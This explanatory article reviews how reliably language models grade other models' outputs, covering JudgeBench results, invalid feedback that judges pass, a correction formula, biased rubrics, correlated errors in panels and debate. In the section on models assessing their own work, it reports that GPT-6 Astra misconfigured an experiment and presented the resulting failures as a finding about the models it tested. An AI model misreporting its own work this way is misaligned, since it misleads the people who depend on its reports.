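JudgeBench, one of the three benchmarks in the study by Norman and colleagues, tests whether a judge recognizes a correct answer. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built it from hard questions with known answers, taken from existing tests. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and checked the answers with a program. A second model also checked them, so that a correct solution in an unusual format wouldn't count as wrong. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o had sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and for each one paired a correct answer with an incorrect one.

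The result is 350 pairs of answers: 154 on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so their style reveals little about which one is correct. The labels don't depend on anyone's preference.

The table shows the results on both benchmarks for six of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested. Random guessing would match the JudgeBench labels half the time.

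| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Agreement, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 81.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 95.6% |

The three OpenAI models are practically tied on MT-Bench, but GPT-5.4 has about twice GPT-4o's kappa on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so choosing it to grade mathematics because of its MT-Bench score would be a serious mistake.

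The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because it found these questions difficult. Tan and colleagues measured this effect by making a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy as a judge was 64.3% on pairs of GPT-4o's answers and 44.8% on pairs of its own. GPT-5.4 might also have scored higher if Norman and colleagues had not switched its reasoning off. In the original JudgeBench tests, the score of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 70.6% at its low reasoning setting to 80.9% at its high one.

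(The original tests give lower scores than the table for the same judge. They show each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as wrong. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with a plain prompt as no better than guessing, but a judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would score only 25% under this rule.)

### Judging an answer and finding one

Checking an answer should be easier than producing it. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models solve the JudgeBench questions themselves. All figures are percentages.

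| Model | Solving, all | Judging, all | Solving, maths | Judging, maths | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

Overall, the models judged answers about as well as they solved problems. Judging was easier than solving in mathematics but harder in programming, perhaps because a flaw in a program can be hard to see without running it. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since a judge can guess between two answers but loses the point if its verdict changes when the answers are swapped.

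If judging ability follows solving ability this closely, Claude Opus 4.6's kappa of 0.875 is weak evidence of how well it judges work at the edge of its own ability, which is often the work a developer most wants to grade. Opus can judge questions that were at the edge of GPT-4o's ability in 2024, but it can probably solve many of those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 44.8% on pairs drawn from its own answers suggests that judges do much worse at the edge of their own ability.

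### Wrong answers that pass

In JudgeBench, a model picks the better of two answers. In many applications, a model instead has to accept or reject a single output. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied the second case in *Beyond Consensus*, using 366 faulty Python programs that students had written for 69 high-school assignments. Fourteen models wrote feedback on the programs, and the same 14 then graded all the feedback as valid or invalid.

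Human experts labelled nearly 6,000 feedback comments from six of the models. About 7.5% of the comments either suggested an incorrect change or described code that wasn't in the program.

Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%).

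Accuracy hides this problem because most of the comments were valid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time on this dataset, while a program that approved every comment would be right 92.5% of the time.

The bias does more damage when more of the outputs are wrong. Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are correct and the same judge grades them. It passes 96% of the correct outputs and 75% of the wrong ones:

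share passed = 0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.576 + 0.300 = 0.876

The judge passes 87.6% of outputs when only 60% are correct, and about a third of the outputs it passes are wrong. It would pass 89.7% of outputs from a better model with 70% correct, so a real gap of 10 points between the two models would shrink to about 2.

No judge in the study is newer than GPT-4.1 or the Gemini 2.5 models, and the JudgeBench results suggest that current judges would catch more errors. The study also covers only one task, so the 25% figure can't be assumed to hold for other tasks.

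#### Recovering the true rate

If the evaluator knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, the inflated figure can be corrected. Let g be the true share of correct outputs, a the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, r the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, and P the share that it passes. Then

P = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − r)

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues base their method on this equation. Solving it for g gives

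g = (P + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

and with the figures above,

g = (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21 = 0.60

To use the formula, the evaluator needs good estimates of a and r from a sample of outputs that people have labelled. Finding enough wrong outputs is the hard part. If the sample contains 100 wrong outputs and the judge rejects 25 of them, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 16.5% to 33.5%. Over that range, the formula gives values of g from 33% to 72%. If only 7.5% of outputs are wrong, people would have to label more than 1,300 to find 100 wrong ones.

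The result is so sensitive because the correction divides by 0.21. If the judge caught 80% of wrong outputs, the divisor would be 0.76, and the same uncertainty would matter much less. If a + r equals 1, the judge passes correct and wrong outputs equally often, and no correction is possible.

The formula also assumes that a and r stay the same from one model to the next. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it marks the mistakes they share as correct. It underrates more accurate models. The paper recommends calibrating every pairing of model and judge on known answers.

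The Singapore team's full method estimates the rates for all 14 judges and all 14 models at once. Without human labels, its largest error averaged 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five models, the error fell to 1.2 points. But only six models had labels, so calibrating on five left just one to test in each trial. The 1.2 is therefore an average of single errors rather than of the largest of several, which makes the method look more accurate than it is.

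Even a perfect correction recovers only the overall rate. It can't tell a teacher which comments to remove before students see them.

### Instructions that mislead a judge

A judge can also fail because of what it is prompted to look for. Li and colleagues studied hidden constraints such as the one in the car wash question, and had GPT-5.4 grade 480 responses from CORE-100. Each response was a choice between two options, so a program could determine the correct grade. GPT-5.4 graded every response with two rubrics. One contained only the question, the correct answer and the response. The other described the scenario's hidden constraint, such as that a drive-through requires a vehicle, and the tempting shortcut.

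With the plain rubric, GPT-5.4 graded all 480 responses correctly. With the other rubric, it correctly graded all 360 responses to questions where the constraint applied, but only 25 of the 120 responses to questions where a small edit had removed the constraint. It marked 95 of the 96 correct answers in that group as wrong, so it must have rejected 119 of the 120 responses, whether or not they were correct.

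A developer who validated this judge only on questions with the constraint would have measured perfect agreement. The result also casts doubt on Li and colleagues' finding that models did worse on questions without the constraint in HOB, their larger benchmark, because the judge there could see the constraint too. Human graders agreed with the judge less often on those questions (75% to 87%) than on questions with the constraint (89% to 97%), so the judge may have marked some correct answers wrong.

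Less relevant additions to a prompt can have similar effects. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed the instructions given to judges of computer code, but not the code itself. Adding a distraction lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. Cues that favoured one option raised accuracy when that option was correct and lowered it when it wasn't, so a judge would look better than it is on a test where the cue happens to favour the correct option.

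### Models assessing their own work

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades them by the standard it expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a flaw in its own setup.

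This single episode is weak evidence about how often models misread their own results, but a model that mistakes a flaw in its own experiment for a discovery shouldn't be the only one to check the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks, and none met the employee standard, so a person would still have to review their output.

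### Using a stronger judge

JudgeBench scores suggest that using a better model helps with these failures, since the best judges of 2026 agree with the correct label about 95% of the time. But a newer or larger model isn't always a better judge.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 as judges. It used three sets of paired answers and one set of single answers with graded labels. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases showed a statistically reliable improvement, both for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. On LLMBar, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM, a broad set of human preferences, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 76.9% and the smallest scored 77.9%.

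None of the MiniMax upgrades made a reliable difference. No judge was best on all four datasets, even with two models from other companies included. The study shows that a developer has to validate a new judge on the task at hand, but it doesn't show that upgrades in general are useless, because these models are cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6. Developers also have reason to regrade old outputs after changing judges, since a new judge can give the same answers a different score.

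### Panels and shared mistakes

A panel of judges that decides by majority vote can correct individual mistakes, but only if the judges make different ones. Yang, Hou and Yang measured this with ρ, the correlation between the judges' errors. At ρ = 0 their errors are independent, and at ρ = 1 the judges are always right or wrong together. If each judge is right with probability p, their statistical model implies that a panel of three is right with probability

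p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1) × (1 − ρ)² / (1 + ρ)

For judges that are each right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of a panel of three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% |

When the researchers sampled the same model repeatedly, the correlation between its errors (ρ) was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3, so extra votes added almost nothing. The accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model on LLMBar rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. A statistical model that accounted for correlated errors typically predicted panel accuracy to within 1 point, while predictions that assumed independent errors were off by 8 or 9 points.

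Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In the same study, mixed panels also did worse than they would have if their models' errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that in 83 cases where another judge had been confidently wrong, a panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82. None of its panels clearly beat the best single judge. Because the agreement was nearly complete, some of the labels may have been wrong and the judges right, but repeated mistakes plausibly explain many of the cases.

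In the Singapore study, more than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of invalid comments. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues did better with a "minority veto", which rejects a comment if at least four judges mark it invalid, but this still rejected only 30.9% of them.

The veto nevertheless estimated each model's success rate to within 2.8 points. That sounds impressive for a panel that misses more than two thirds of the errors. It is possible because the veto also rejected 4.5% of valid comments, and when 92.5% of comments are valid, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out:

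0.925 × 0.955 + 0.075 × 0.691 ≈ 0.935

If only 60% of the comments were valid, the same panel would pass about 85%. The researchers chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so this method also needs labelled data.

Some evidence favours panels. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes Jury-on-Demand, a system that selects judges instead of always using the same ones. It outperformed both fixed panels and the best single judge. On one task, a simple average of all the judges did worse than the best single judge (0.58 against 0.63), and a weighted panel did slightly better than either (0.65). The best judge also changed with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best at checking whether a summary stuck to its source, but one of the worst at checking whether the summary was complete. A panel is therefore most useful when the evaluator knows which judges to trust on each task.

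### Debate between judges

In a debate, judges see and answer each other's arguments before the final verdict. Yang, Hou and Yang ran debates of up to three rounds on LLMBar. When the smallest Qwen3 model debated GLM-5.1, a much stronger judge, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. Pairs of strong judges, or of judges from the same family, gained 0.5 to 5 points.

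The pattern suggests that the weaker judge mostly adopted the stronger one's verdicts. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% together, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so the debate took more computation without improving on the stronger judge. The gains may also be partly an artefact, because the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first-round reply. For this reason, and because they didn't save the raw replies, the researchers treat the result as only suggestive.

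ChatEval, an older system in which several models debate, scored 34.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 50.9% for GPT-4o with a plain prompt. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect a debate to find errors that none of its participants can recognize.

### Giving the judge the answer

A reference answer helps more reliably because the judge only has to decide whether two answers match, without solving the problem. GPT-5.4's 480 correct grades with the plain rubric are an extreme case, since each response was a choice between two labelled options. A reference solution also prevented most of GPT-4's grading mistakes on the MT-Bench mathematics questions, even though GPT-4 had written it.

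Detailed marking criteria can play a similar role when there is no single correct answer. *Magis-Bench* (2026) used 74 questions from Brazilian exams for prospective judges and had four models grade answers using the official rubrics. The four graders ranked 23 models in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. They also gave almost perfect scores to answers written with access to the rubric. Grading one model cost between $4.43 and $5.91 per grader, far less than a legal expert would charge.

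This is good evidence that the grades are consistent, but weaker evidence that they are right, because judges that miss the same legal error will still agree. An answer written from the rubric is also easy to grade. A harder test would include answers that mention everything in the rubric but apply the law incorrectly.

### Where the case for trust holds

The case for model judges is strongest on subjective questions. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that on these questions, well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. That is a fair standard, because when two editors disagree about which essay is better, a model cannot agree with both.

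But this isn't true of every subjective task. In the study by Yang, Hou and Yang, the best judge on PandaLM had a kappa of 0.753, while people reached 0.920, but on a set of technical support answers the best judge had 0.620 and people 0.562. As on PandaLM, models fell short of human agreement on toxicity in RTP-LX. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fairer test, which groups items by how much the human raters agree and compares the judge with a rater left out of each group. The grouping matters because a judge's disagreement with people is much less worrying on items that divide them than on items where they all agree.

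If a program can check the answer to a question of fact or logic, the evaluator should use one, such as unit tests for code or a proof checker for mathematics. If the correct answer is known but can be worded in different ways, a model that is given that answer is a reasonable judge. If neither option is available, the model has to be able to solve the problem itself, and the evaluator shouldn't assume that it can.

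The best way to find out whether a model's grades can be trusted is to compare them with human labels on a sample from the real task. The sample should contain enough wrong outputs to measure how many the judge catches, and the evaluator should report that figure separately from the share of correct outputs the judge accepts. For Li and colleagues' questions, the sample would also need cases where the constraint is absent. Norman and colleagues recommend using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness, as well as repeating runs and swapping the order of the answers. Public benchmarks can help rule out bad judges, but they can't supply the error rates used in the correction formula.

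How accurate a judge needs to be depends on the consequences of a mistake. In the Singapore study, 7.5% of comments were wrong before any screening. A judge that passed 96% of valid comments and rejected 25% of wrong ones would reduce that to 6.0% among the comments it passed, and about two thirds of the comments it rejected would be valid. That is too little protection for a student who will act on the advice, and far too little for a patient. The same judge might still be good enough to choose which drafts an editor reads first, where a mistake wastes only a few minutes.

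For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes estimating when a panel's members are likely to miss the same errors, and sending only the risky approvals to a second check against sources. Many systems send a case to a person only when the judges disagree, which would miss every error that the judges share. An evaluator who has time to review 100 outputs should therefore include a random sample of the ones that every judge approved.
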